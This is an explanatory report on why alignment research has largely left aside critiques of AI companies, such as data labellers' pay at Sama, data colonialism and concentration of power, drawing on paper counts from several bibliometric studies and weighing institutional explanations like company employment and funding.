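# Why alignment research left critiques of AI companies aside: the institutional explanations

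## What are the critiques of AI companies, and what could explain their neglect?

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals and values that people intend. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT first learn to predict how a text continues, and a model can become very good at that while still giving false, abusive or dangerous answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment as a leading strand of AI safety. The wider field also covers robustness (whether a system holds up under unusual or hostile inputs), dangerous capabilities and loss of human control. Frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models, have their own alignment teams.

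The field's best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, lay it out in three stages. Engineers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further on a curated set of prompts and good responses. Human raters then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to give any answer a score. Finally the engineers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

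$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer *y* to answer *y′* for prompt *x*. On the right, *r* is the score and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for *y* gives about 73%. This method needs a great many paid human judgements, so the people who make them are close to the centre of alignment work.

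Scholars in and around AI ethics, along with journalists and workers' groups, accuse AI companies of exploiting the people who label their data, taking data without fair compensation, and concentrating economic and political power. AI ethics is a separate field from alignment research. Its researchers study fairness, accountability and the social harms of AI systems, and meet mainly at two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society). Alignment researchers have taken up other social critiques, such as complaints about biased answers or whose values a model reflects, more readily than critiques of AI companies. Several researchers have tried to measure this gap.

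### Data work

Data work is the paid labelling, rating and filtering of the material that companies use to train and test AI models. The best-known case began in November 2021, when OpenAI started sending tens of thousands of snippets of text to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with an office in Nairobi. Some described child sexual abuse, murder or torture in detail. Sama's workers labelled the snippets so that OpenAI could train a detector for such text and build it into ChatGPT. This was safety work in the ordinary sense, though it wasn't RLHF, since nobody was ranking a chatbot's answers.

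*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that Sama's Kenyan workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, had a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings a month (about $170), plus roughly $70 because the material was explicit. Even those who hit every target took home no more than $1.44 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, though the two figures are not directly comparable because the labellers' pay is after tax.

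Both companies disputed parts of this. Sama put the range at $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts, and said the $12.50 also had to cover premises, benefits and team leaders. Three workers said Sama expected them to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift; Sama said 70. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that pay and mental health care were Sama's responsibility. Perrigo's wage figures are hard to dismiss because they rest on payslips and internal documents. The evidence of psychological harm is weaker, since it comes from four anonymous workers who each said the work had scarred them.

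It was also a small project, with about three dozen workers and three contracts worth about $200,000 in total, and Sama cancelled it in February 2022, eight months early. The same way of organising the work continued after the project ended. In April 2026 Sama announced that it would lay off 1,108 people after Meta ended a large contract in Nairobi (Associated Press, 2026). One of them, called Grace in *How AI’s Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), had been with the firm for over a decade and earned 30,000 shillings a month before tax, about $230. In dollars that is close to what a junior labeller on the OpenAI project had earned with the bonus, though the jobs differed. According to SOMO, a Dutch research centre that investigates multinationals, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediary companies for data work (cited in Arends, 2026).

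In November 2026, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* that Sama had told its creditors in a letter that it was liquidating its assets. In a long-running legal dispute with the firm, former content moderators who screened Facebook posts are seeking $1.6 billion in compensation. Sama has said in its defence that it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support, which is hard to reconcile with the payslips from the OpenAI project. Other Kenyan workers have organised through the Data Labelers Association, which Koebler (2026) describes in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. The association wants higher pay, proper mental health care, better benefits and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements for people who often earn a few dollars a day.

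### Data colonialism

Data colonialism is the thesis that taking people's data for profit continues the colonial taking of resources. The media sociologist Nick Couldry and the communication scholar Ulises Mejias argued for it in *The Costs of Connection* (2019). In *Decolonial AI Alignment*, Varshney (2023) distinguishes colonialism, which is one country's control and exploitation of another, from coloniality, which is the domination that persists after formal rule has ended, including domination over what counts as knowledge. Scholars who apply the idea to AI list "extractivism" among its mechanisms, by which they mean the extraction of labour and materials as well as data. On this view, a company that trains a closed model on the world's text and sells access to it plays the role of the colonial power.

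For example, OpenAI trained GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, on hundreds of billions of words scraped from the internet, and the people who wrote them had no say. Branford and Kraft (2026) note in *The Benchmark Trap* that critics call such scraping extractive and often associate it with breaches of licences and intellectual property rights.

Copying a text leaves the author in possession of it, unlike seizing land. This difference weakens the analogy but doesn't answer the complaint, much of which is about who benefits. Varshney writes that a few powerful companies grow richer through the work of people in poor communities, which keep little of the benefit and bear much of the harm. Some of the workers make the comparison themselves. At a meeting of the Data Labelers Association in Nairobi, Koebler heard a speaker liken Apple and Meta to the chartered company that once ran British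 East Africa.

A single product can also involve both data-taking and data work. Sama's staff in Nairobi helped to train the AI in Meta's Ray-Ban glasses, and in February 2026 the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* revealed that the glasses captured intimate footage, with little openness about what happened to it afterwards. Kenya's data protection regulator confirmed on March 31 that it had opened an investigation, according to HapaKenya (2026). The investigation concerns only privacy, so it should not be counted as a finding of colonialism. The disclosure may also have harmed the workers. Grace told Arends that staff had heard Meta pulled its contract because of the newspaper's story.

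### Concentration of power

The remaining critique is that economic and political control over AI is becoming concentrated in a few companies or people. Branford and Kraft describe how benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, contribute to this. The developers of the top-scoring model win citations, prestige and public trust. Because competitive models cost more and more to build, these rewards increasingly go to industry-funded laboratories, whose priorities then shape what everyone else tries to build. This can happen without anyone behaving badly. Branford and Kraft draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which ordinary, individually defensible practices can add up to a systematic wrong.

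Their main case, however, does involve questionable conduct. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a model called o3 and advertised its results on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and the two organisations had agreed to keep this quiet until o3 came out. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems, though none of this proves that it did. The case is evidence about control, because a company had funded the benchmark by which the public would judge its product without outsiders knowing.

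A purchase can have a similar effect further up the supply chain. In June 2025 Meta was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a data-labelling firm that also served Google and OpenAI, and had hired its chief executive. Fortune (2025) reported concern that Meta might now see into its rivals' development work. Google planned to cut its ties with Scale, and OpenAI was phasing out its work with the firm. Both had enough money to go elsewhere, but smaller laboratories and the labellers themselves have fewer such options.

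### Company conduct and model behaviour

Better training would not resolve these charges, though it would resolve most of the social critiques that alignment researchers do discuss. If a company retrained its chatbot until it behaved perfectly, the chatbot would no longer insult women or give only Western answers to moral questions. The Kenyan labellers whose work went into making ChatGPT less toxic would still have their complaint, because even complete success in that work would not have raised their pay. A different contract, a limit on exposure or direct employment would help them, and those are decisions for managers. Margarida Silva, who wrote the SOMO report, told Arends that the big technology companies could use their power to secure good working conditions "if they wanted to".

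Data colonialism is harder to separate from alignment, since choosing training data is part of training a model. But consent and payment are not properties of the finished model, so two models could give identical answers even if one company had licensed its text and the other had taken it without permission. Concentration of power is easier to separate from alignment, and a better-behaved model might even increase that concentration by winning its owner more customers.

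Critics and researchers can also turn a complaint about AI companies into a technical question for alignment research, though part of the complaint is usually lost. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, for example, ask how the strain raters work under affects the training data. In their version of the Bradley–Terry formula, the score depends on the rater's state *s* as well as on the answer, so the reward model learns from an average over raters' states. If distress consistently biases judgements in one direction, collecting more labels will not remove the bias. This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they concede that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with less from ranking answers.

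If they are right, a company could fix its data by giving raters shorter shifts and real counselling. But it could also throw out the suspect labels, or replace the raters with AI judges, as Smart and colleagues say alignment researchers increasingly do. The data might then improve while the workers gained nothing. Varshney treats colonialism in a similar way, acknowledging the extraction of labour and data but then turning to a different mechanism, the imposition of one moral outlook through a model's training. Part of Varshney's remedy, more open models, does concern what companies choose to release, but the rest concerns how to align a model.

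### What "left aside" can mean

Reading lists, conferences and citations are divided by field, so an alignment researcher who never writes about data workers may never have come across the critique. The ignorance can be mutual. Varshney observes that earlier work on colonialism and AI had not engaged much with alignment either.

A researcher may also know the critique well and think it irrelevant to the job. That can be a reasonable judgement. Someone who studies how reward models fail may believe that the wages of Kenyan data labellers are a serious matter, but one for labour lawyers to deal with. But it can be a poor judgement if the wages turn out to affect the labels.

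Another explanation is avoidance, the only one that the word "silence" accurately describes. The researcher thinks the critique is sound and relevant but doesn't raise it because they could lose a job, a grant or a colleague's goodwill.

Counting published papers cannot show whether researchers were unaware of a critique, judged it irrelevant, or avoided it, because the critique goes unmentioned in all three cases. Interviews and comparisons of what researchers say in different settings can help distinguish them. Researchers who never encountered a critique will not cite it or recognise it when an interviewer raises it. Those who judged it irrelevant should be able to explain why, and should give much the same explanation after changing employer. If researchers avoided it, what they say in private should differ from what they publish, or what they write should change after they leave their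 employer.

### Institutional explanations and their predictions

Smart and colleagues collect some of the reasons critics have given for the field's narrowness. They quote Dai's complaint that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise". Earlier work by Ahmed, one of the co-authors, found AI safety proposals converging on a few technical solutions that ignore work from outside the community. Smart and colleagues also cite Gebru and Torres for the view that talk of AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability. Money, insularity and the focus on catastrophe are therefore all possible explanations, but each can be tested only if it implies something that could turn out false.

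The table sets out four explanations in that form. In the table, catastrophic risk means the risk of very large harm, up to human extinction. Effective altruism is a movement that directs money and careers to where its members estimate they do the most good, and it has been a major funder of AI safety.

| Explanation | How researchers come to leave the critiques aside | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
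|---|---|---|---|
| Employment inside AI companies | Staff avoid topics that could cost them their pay, their access to models or permission to publish | Researchers outside the companies take the critiques up | Outsiders ignore them just as much |
| Priorities of philanthropic funders | Funders, many with ties to effective altruism, pay for some topics and not for others | Topics follow grants: work on a critique grows after a funder starts to pay for it | Researchers choose the same topics with or without the grants |
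| Ranking of catastrophe above present harm | Researchers know the critiques and judge the harms too small to come first | A critique gets in once someone recasts it as a route to catastrophe | Recast critiques stay out as well |
| Division from AI ethics | The two fields read, cite and meet separately, so researchers seldom come across the critiques | Contact with AI ethics, through co-authors or shared conferences, raises uptake | Researchers with plenty of contact still leave them out |

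None of these predictions is decisive alone. If researchers outside the companies do write more about data work, employment might be the cause, but there might also be a selection effect, since people who care about labour conditions may never apply to OpenAI. Following the same people as they join or leave the companies would help separate the two explanations. If outside researchers don't write more about data work, that result would be ambiguous too, because a university researcher who hopes for a job at a frontier company, or relies on one for access to its models, has some of an employee's reasons for caution.

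A correlation between grants and research topics wouldn't show that funding explains the neglect. Researchers may choose topics that attract grants, or funders may back what researchers already want to do, so which came first matters more than the correlation. Contact with AI ethics has the same problem as an explanation, because the alignment researchers who go to FAccT were probably already sympathetic to it.

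Differences among the three critiques provide another way to test the explanations. It is easy to imagine concentration of power as a catastrophe in which a company, or a single person, uses advanced AI to take lasting control of a country. It is much harder to present a labeller's pay of $230 a month that way. If the ranking of harms explains the neglect, the critique about power should have entered the field well before the one about wages. Fear for one's job gives no reason to expect that order and could produce the reverse, since an employee who calls the company itself too powerful is probably taking a bigger risk than one who asks for better pay for a contractor's workers.

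## How far has alignment research left these critiques aside?

Alignment research has neglected the three critiques to different degrees. AI safety papers rarely, if ever, discuss data work. They treat the taking of data mainly as a problem of what models memorise and repeat. They do discuss some kinds of concentrated power, including AI-assisted coups. Data work is a rare topic in AI ethics too, so the reasons for its neglect are probably not unique to alignment researchers.

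*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. The study appeared in March 2026, and its October revision covers 3,555 papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh wanted to find problems that AI ethics and AI safety could work on together rather than to measure neglect, and some of their figures are easy to misread as measures of neglect.

### Topics in 3,555 papers

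The ethics half of the collection, 1,775 papers, consists of the FAccT and AIES proceedings since 2018. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compiled the other half, 1,780 papers, from an earlier review of theirs and the output of 35 organisations and some individual researchers. The organisations include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but also policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the RAND Corporation. Including policy groups is useful here because they are more likely than teams working on training methods to publish papers about corporate power.

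One of the two researchers then read each paper's title and abstract, in random order, and gave the paper up to three risk labels. The labels came from lists of 60 ethics risks and 56 safety risks, which the pair had drawn up after exploring the papers with text-mining software.

Sixteen papers received the label for abuse of data workers, which includes the human cost of RLHF as an example. Non-consensual mass data collection had 74 papers, and corporate capture of governance, in which companies bend the rules meant to restrain them, had 75. Bias in automated decisions had 843, nearly a quarter of the collection and more than fifty times the figure for data workers.

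None of these labels matches a critique exactly. Mass data collection, for example, includes surveillance unrelated to training chatbots, and a company can become enormously powerful without capturing its regulator. A separate list of labels for remedies includes "labor and crowdwork conditions", which has 59 papers. That label is broader than abuse of data workers and may include studies of software that manages employees, or of jobs lost to automation. Even so, 59 papers is under 2% of the total.

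The published counts combine both halves of the collection. A safety paper about labellers' pay could have received the ethics label, so some of the sixteen papers might be from the safety side. Even if all sixteen were, they would make up less than 1% of the 1,780.

The list of safety risks gives a further hint, since it has no label for data work or corporate capture. A topic didn't need many papers to be included, since the label for the consciousness and welfare of AI systems has three. The list does include political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups, with 20 papers, so one form of concentrated power is an established safety topic. That topic concerns seizure of the state, and the list doesn't include the market power of the company that built the system.

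Another safety label, inadvertent violations of privacy and copyright (36 papers), is related to the missing critiques but doesn't fully cover them. It is grouped with risks that come from not understanding what a model is doing. On the origins of training data, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that ethics papers deal with learning from other people's intellectual property, while safety papers deal with memorisation and performance. On this view, it is a safety problem if a model recites a novel, but not if a company trains the model on that novel without paying for it. They also list non-consensual data collection among the risks that almost only ethics researchers study, which is the most direct evidence they give on any of the three critiques.

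The other category covers wrong or noisy labels in training data (32 papers), which researchers can correct without asking who made them. Seventy-eight papers cover fine-tuning with human or AI feedback, which is counted as a remedy, about five times as many as cover the abuse of data workers.

### A larger count, with the same gap

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, allows a check on these numbers. It covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Seven of the conferences are for machine learning and language technology, and three, including FAccT and AIES, are for ethics. The study's main purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities, but its method required assigning a topic to every paper on ethics or safety.

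A language model used titles and abstracts to sort the papers into ethics, safety, the reliability of ordinary systems, and everything else. A newer version of the same model then rechecked the ethics and safety papers, dropped those that mentioned ethics or safety only in passing, and assigned each remaining paper one main topic. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. A model from a different developer chose the same broad group of topics for 85% of the papers in a sample.

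Labour and data work was the main topic of 58 ethics papers, or 1.4%. Another 42 were mainly about perspectives from the Global South and decolonial work, the closest topic to data colonialism, and 190 were mainly about copyright, consent and the origins of data. Fairness and discrimination was the main topic of 1,778 papers, about thirty times as many as labour and data work.

| Critique | Nearest risk labels in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (3,555 papers, both fields) | Nearest main topics in Silva (4,226 ethics papers) |
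|---|---|---|
| Data work | Abuse of data workers: 16 | Labour and data work: 58 |
| Data colonialism | Non-consensual mass data collection: 74 | Copyright, consent and origins of data: 190; Global South and decolonial work: 42 |
| Concentration of power | Corporate capture of governance: 75; political destabilisation and AI-assisted coups: 20 | No matching topic |
| Bias, for comparison | Bias in automated decisions: 843 | Fairness and discrimination: 1,778 |

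The columns use different definitions and shouldn't be added up, but in each one data work ranks well below the taking of data, and both rank far below bias. Silva's figures in the table cover only ethics papers, so they also show that ethics researchers themselves seldom make data work their main subject, which the combined counts can't show.

Researchers were studying data work years before OpenAI sent its first snippets to Nairobi. *Digital Labor* (2025), a review of research on crowdwork (paid online piecework, much of it data labelling), lists 34 papers from 2015 to 2017 and another 42 from 2018 to 2020. The earlier papers dealt mostly with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and raised the problem of hidden workers behind services that appear automatic. The later ones looked more at workers in poorer countries. Much of this research may have appeared outside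 the conferences that Silva and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted. If so, an alignment researcher who began to read FAccT papers would find a good deal about bias and very little about wages.

Silva's figures for safety research are harder to use. Silva adapted the list of safety topics from the field's own published research agendas, including one by Anthropic's alignment team, and it has no entry for labour. Like Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's list, it has an entry for the welfare of AI systems (one paper). But the definition of ethics research includes the unjust distribution of burdens, so the model would probably have classed a paper on labellers' pay as ethics, whoever wrote it. The absence of labour from safety research is therefore partly a result of how the papers were sorted.

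Silva saw the same difficulty with race and avoided it by counting the safety papers that mention race at all. Eight of the 2,182 do, six of them only in passing. There is no such count for labour. The closest substitute is a count of abstracts that mention, even in one sentence, any harm AI does to people or social groups. It found 246 safety papers (11%), compared with 78% of ethics papers. If safety papers raise complaints about data work in their abstracts, most of those papers should be among the 246. The count could have missed some, because a coder might attribute low pay to the contractor rather than to AI.

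The average also combines branches of research with different rates. In alignment training, the branch that includes RLHF, 17% of abstracts mention harm to people, or roughly 68 of 398 papers. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, 2% do. Researchers who train models on human judgements are therefore more likely than most of their colleagues to write about harm to people. They usually mean people whom a model's answers might hurt, judging by the most common terms for harm in safety abstracts, which include "harmful", "outputs" and "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets a model to break its own rules).

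### Papers that address the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also asked how each paper deals with the field it doesn't belong to, and this part of the study produced its most quotable number. They distinguish four modes of engagement:

- *Radical confrontation* is an attempt to discredit the other field.
- *Disengagement* is the absence of any real exchange with it.
- *Compartmentalised coexistence* puts the concerns of both fields side by side and leaves their disagreements alone.
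- *Critical bridging* takes on the disagreements and looks for work that the two fields could do jointly.

To sort the papers, they had a language model give each one two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it brings the ideas of both fields into one framework. A paper with high engagement and low integration, such as a polemic, is classed as confrontational. The reverse is classed as coexistence, and high scores on both are classed as bridging. They checked the scoring by hand on 272 papers and reached final agreement values of 0.68 and 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, 1 is perfect agreement, and 0.61 to 0.80 is conventionally considered substantial. That level of agreement still leaves room for errors that would matter in a small group of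 papers.

By this measure 95.4% of the papers are disengaged. That leaves 163, of which 32 are confrontational, 72 coexist and 59 bridge.

The 95.4% figure includes ethics papers, which mostly ignore AI safety, so it is not the share of alignment research that ignores critiques of AI companies. The model's instructions also explicitly ruled out counting a shared topic as engagement. A safety paper that deals with fairness or privacy gets the lowest engagement score unless it also discusses AI ethics as a field. A careful alignment paper on the wages of raters could therefore be scored as disengaged, as could a paper on ranking algorithms whose author had no reason to mention either field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores can only detect that engagement is absent, and they describe most of the disengaged papers as narrow technical or empirical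 work.

The 163 papers that do engage are more informative, because here the model read the full text and recorded which risks and remedies were central to the argument. It built up its list of codes from the papers themselves, so the list did not depend on what anyone expected to find. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the results as percentages of each mode. Converted into papers, they look like this:

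| Code | Confrontation (32 papers) | Coexistence (72) | Bridging (59) | All 163 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour exploitation | 5 (16%) | 0 | 1 (2%) | 6 |
| Concentration of power | 6 (19%) | 10 (14%) | 9 (15%) | 25 |
| Surveillance and privacy harms | 3 (9%) | 9 (12%) | 12 (20%) | 24 |
| Catastrophic and existential risk | 5 (16%) | 7 (10%) | 9 (15%) | 21 |
| Bias and discrimination | 9 (28%) | 25 (35%) | 16 (27%) | 50 |

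The contrast between the modes on labour exploitation is only suggestive. It depends on six papers, and "16% of confrontational papers" means five of them. If the six had fallen at random among the 163, five or more would have landed in the confrontational group about once in 900 tries. But if the model had put just one of those five in another mode, the odds would be about one in 70, and in a table of some eighty codes a few are bound to look lopsided by chance.

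If the pattern is real, labour exploitation comes up mainly when one field is attacking the other. The attacks probably come from the ethics side, though the table does not divide the papers by field. Such papers can be harsh. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh quote one, without naming it, that warns policymakers against "speculative fiction masquerading as expertise". An alignment researcher who first read about the Kenyan labellers in a paper like that might remember the insult better than what the labellers were paid.

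Concentration of power, by contrast, has much the same share in all three modes, so authors who want the two fields to cooperate bring it up about as often as authors who don't. It appears in 25 papers, slightly more than catastrophic and existential risk. The codes record what a paper discusses, so some of the 25 may argue that the danger is exaggerated. The taking of data has no code of its own in the table, which lists only codes with at least three papers. The nearest code is privacy and surveillance, which covers what companies and governments learn about people more than what they owe those people for their data.

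Any explanation of the neglect must above all account for this difference between the critiques. The ranking of catastrophe above present harm would explain it better than employees' caution would, but alignment researchers may simply take up critiques that resemble the problems they already work on, which would explain it just as well.

Two of the papers show what happens when alignment research does take up a critique. Huang and colleagues, whom Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh place under coexistence, start from a complaint about power, that developers "should not be the sole deciders" of how a language model behaves. They respond by using public deliberation as a method of alignment, which gives members of the public a say over the model's conduct but leaves the company's ownership and profits as they were. Varshney's paper on decolonial alignment, one of the bridging papers, is about how to align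 a model, but the collection counts it as ethics research because it came out at AIES. This way of classifying papers may explain some of the neglect on the safety side: researchers who take a critique of AI companies seriously send their papers to ethics conferences, so the papers aren't counted as safety research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh deliberately exclude funding, lobbying and other economic influences from their study, though they suspect these may be the main cause of the confrontations. Their counts can show which critiques are missing, but they are not evidence for one cause over another.

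### Which papers count as safety research

A good part of the safety collection is only loosely about AI safety. The most common safety risk in it, with 282 papers, is "suboptimal modeling choices", and another 114 papers concern systems that simply perform badly. This is partly because the collection includes 383 papers from the earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). *AI Safety for Everyone* searched two academic databases in November 2023 for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". It screened the results by hand, but the largest group of papers it kept was about noise and outliers, for example how to train a classifier when some training labels are wrong. Other papers dealt with the control of robots and other physical systems.

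The count includes papers on topics such as outlier detection, where nobody would expect a discussion of Kenyan data workers' pay. These papers enlarge the denominator, so every social critique looks rarer than it is among people who would call themselves alignment researchers. Excluding them would raise the percentages, perhaps by a lot, but sixteen papers on the abuse of data workers would still not be a substantial literature.

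Silva used a narrower definition of safety and kept a separate class for robustness and reliability in ordinary systems. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), a study mainly of co-authorship, had sorted many of the same papers using a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that it had classed as safety, Silva's method put only 27% in that class, 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. The two methods agreed on 81% of ethics papers. Researchers evidently agree more about what counts as AI ethics than about what counts as AI safety, so any single percentage for how much safety research neglects something depends partly on how safety was defined.

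Even under the narrower definition, few abstracts mention harm to people. Silva's 2,182 papers are mostly about interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour from models, and alignment training, which are recognisably the work of today's safety teams. Older papers don't explain the scarcity, because safety research grew so fast, from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, that more than half of the papers are from 2025. The share of abstracts that mention harm to people also barely moved, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

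Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did find that safety papers have been growing more similar to ethics papers. They turned each abstract into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the two fields were each year. They warn that the recent convergence may partly reflect AI writing tools, which make everyone's prose more alike. Silva's results give some support to that explanation, since mentions of people in safety abstracts stayed flat and should have risen if the fields' concerns were really converging.

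Both studies mostly miss what papers say outside their titles and abstracts. Silva's model used only those parts, and so did the annotator who assigned the risk labels. If a paper on RLHF reported its raters' pay in an appendix, or admitted in a closing paragraph that the work was distressing, those remarks would not affect the topic counts. They would not amount to taking up the critique, but they would show that the researchers knew about it.

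Silva also excludes preprints, workshops and company reports, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include papers that organisations list on their own websites, reviewed or not, so the two studies partly cover each other's gaps. Neither covers blog posts. This is a serious omission because much of the argument in alignment research takes place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, websites where researchers post ideas and dispute them in the comments. In their 2025 review, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh called the forums central to discussion of AI safety in some communities and said that a comprehensive analysis would have to include them. They left blog posts out again in their 2026 study because posts usually lack the metadata that the study's methods need.

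Leaving out forum posts could distort the picture in either direction. Posts are quick to write and need no reviewer's approval, so a researcher might use them to raise doubts about data work that would never make it into a paper. If an alignment researcher had posted every month about wages at Sama but published papers only on reward models, both studies would record them as having said nothing about data work. But the forums might instead be more dismissive of such critiques than the papers are.

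## Do AI companies set the topics of alignment research?

AI companies largely decide what their own alignment staff publish, and researchers elsewhere cite that work heavily. But most AI safety papers come from people outside the leading companies, who have left many of the same awkward topics alone. Employment inside a company can therefore explain only part of the neglect, unless the companies also influence researchers they don't employ. Some evidence suggests they can, but most of it concerns research on social media, tobacco and medicine rather than alignment.

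### Where the research happens

AI safety is a small field. In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety, which includes alignment, and another 500 on policy and other non-technical work, according to rough estimates from organisations' staff pages and publications. In a March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) estimated how many people the leading companies employ on safety. *Safety's rounding error*, a commentary on the column, gives the figure as about 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of these safety staff and xAI two or three.

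Olson doesn't define a safety role, so the count may include people who handle abuse by users as well as alignment researchers. If the two estimates are roughly comparable, company staff make up something like a third of everyone who works on AI safety, although they are a tiny part of their employers' workforce.

The companies' share of conference papers is smaller. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences, accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026 (NeurIPS only to 2025), of which 2,328 dealt with AI safety. Google DeepMind staff wrote or co-wrote 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the safety papers, since some may be counted more than once. The companies' share of all safety research is probably higher, because they also publish a good deal on their own websites. Their researchers also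 act as mentors in other organisations' projects.

The companies' influence looks much greater when measured by citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with six leading American universities. It covered papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) from January 2020 to March 2025, and divided the credit for each paper among its authors. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

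By this count, the companies published fewer papers than the universities (1,527 compared with 3,578) but received more citations (119,845 compared with 78,858). OpenAI's papers averaged 278 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. In research on safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. The data omitted OpenAI's main paper on training models with human feedback, which had about 13,000 citations and would have increased the companies' lead.

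Citations show that other researchers use or discuss a company's work, but not that the company chose their topics. Joint papers give little sign of that either. Among 200 prominent AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each contributed more than any other institution, but elite universities were at the centre of the co-authorship network. The three companies scored much lower on the measure of centrality, which is high for institutions that work with well-connected ones. This suggests that the companies' staff write mostly with one another. Strauss and colleagues also found surprisingly little co-authorship between the companies they studied and universities.

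The 200 papers came from a hand-picked list of landmark work and expert reading lists, so a wider collection might give different results. Universities may also look more central than they are, because a graduate student who spends a few months on a safety fellowship with a company mentor might still list a university as their affiliation. The people who connect separate parts of the network are disproportionately researchers who have worked in more than one place, most of whom moved in mid-career. If companies set topics for the rest of the field, they probably do so less through joint papers than through researchers who move between institutions, results that others build on and resources that others need.

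### What companies and universities publish

Strauss and colleagues picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "safety", "fairness" and "alignment", then used a language model to check the results and sort the papers into eight categories. Company research was concentrated in alignment and in testing and evaluation, both of which were growing quickly. Universities did most of the work on ethics and bias.

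Strauss and colleagues write at one point that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias, but in their fuller discussion they claim only that such work is far more prominent in academic research. They also say that companies have moved from treating bias as a statistical disparity that researchers can measure in a product's results to treating it as a matter of the model's personality, which developers can adjust before release. This is a good example of a social critique entering alignment research in a form that suits a developer.

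Safety made up about 16% of the companies' papers on generative AI, compared with 12% of the universities' papers, but the two groups differed in which risks they studied. Strauss and colleagues searched all the papers for eight areas where AI in everyday use could do serious harm or get its developer sued. They found 67 company papers (4% of the companies' total) and 217 university papers (6%). The table gives the count and implied rate for each area, and some papers fall into more than one.

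| Area | University papers | Company papers | Per 1,000 university papers | Per 1,000 company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 14.8 | 5.9 |
| Misinformation, including spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 14.8 | 5.2 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 10.1 | 5.9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| Effects on behaviour, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
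| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 | 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Copyright and the origins of content | 3 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

The gap between 4% and 6% is too small for researchers' employers alone to explain why these areas were neglected. At the university rate, the companies would have produced about 93 papers on them instead of 67, so working for a company accounts for at most 26 missing papers. University researchers had no employer's product to protect, and they still wrote only three papers on copyright and none on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

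The average hides some differences that look commercial. The universities wrote about misinformation at almost three times the companies' rate, while the companies wrote about accuracy at twice the universities' rate. A chatbot that invents facts is a poor product, so its developer has a good reason to study the problem. Without accuracy, the gap widens to roughly 3% for the companies against 5% for the universities.

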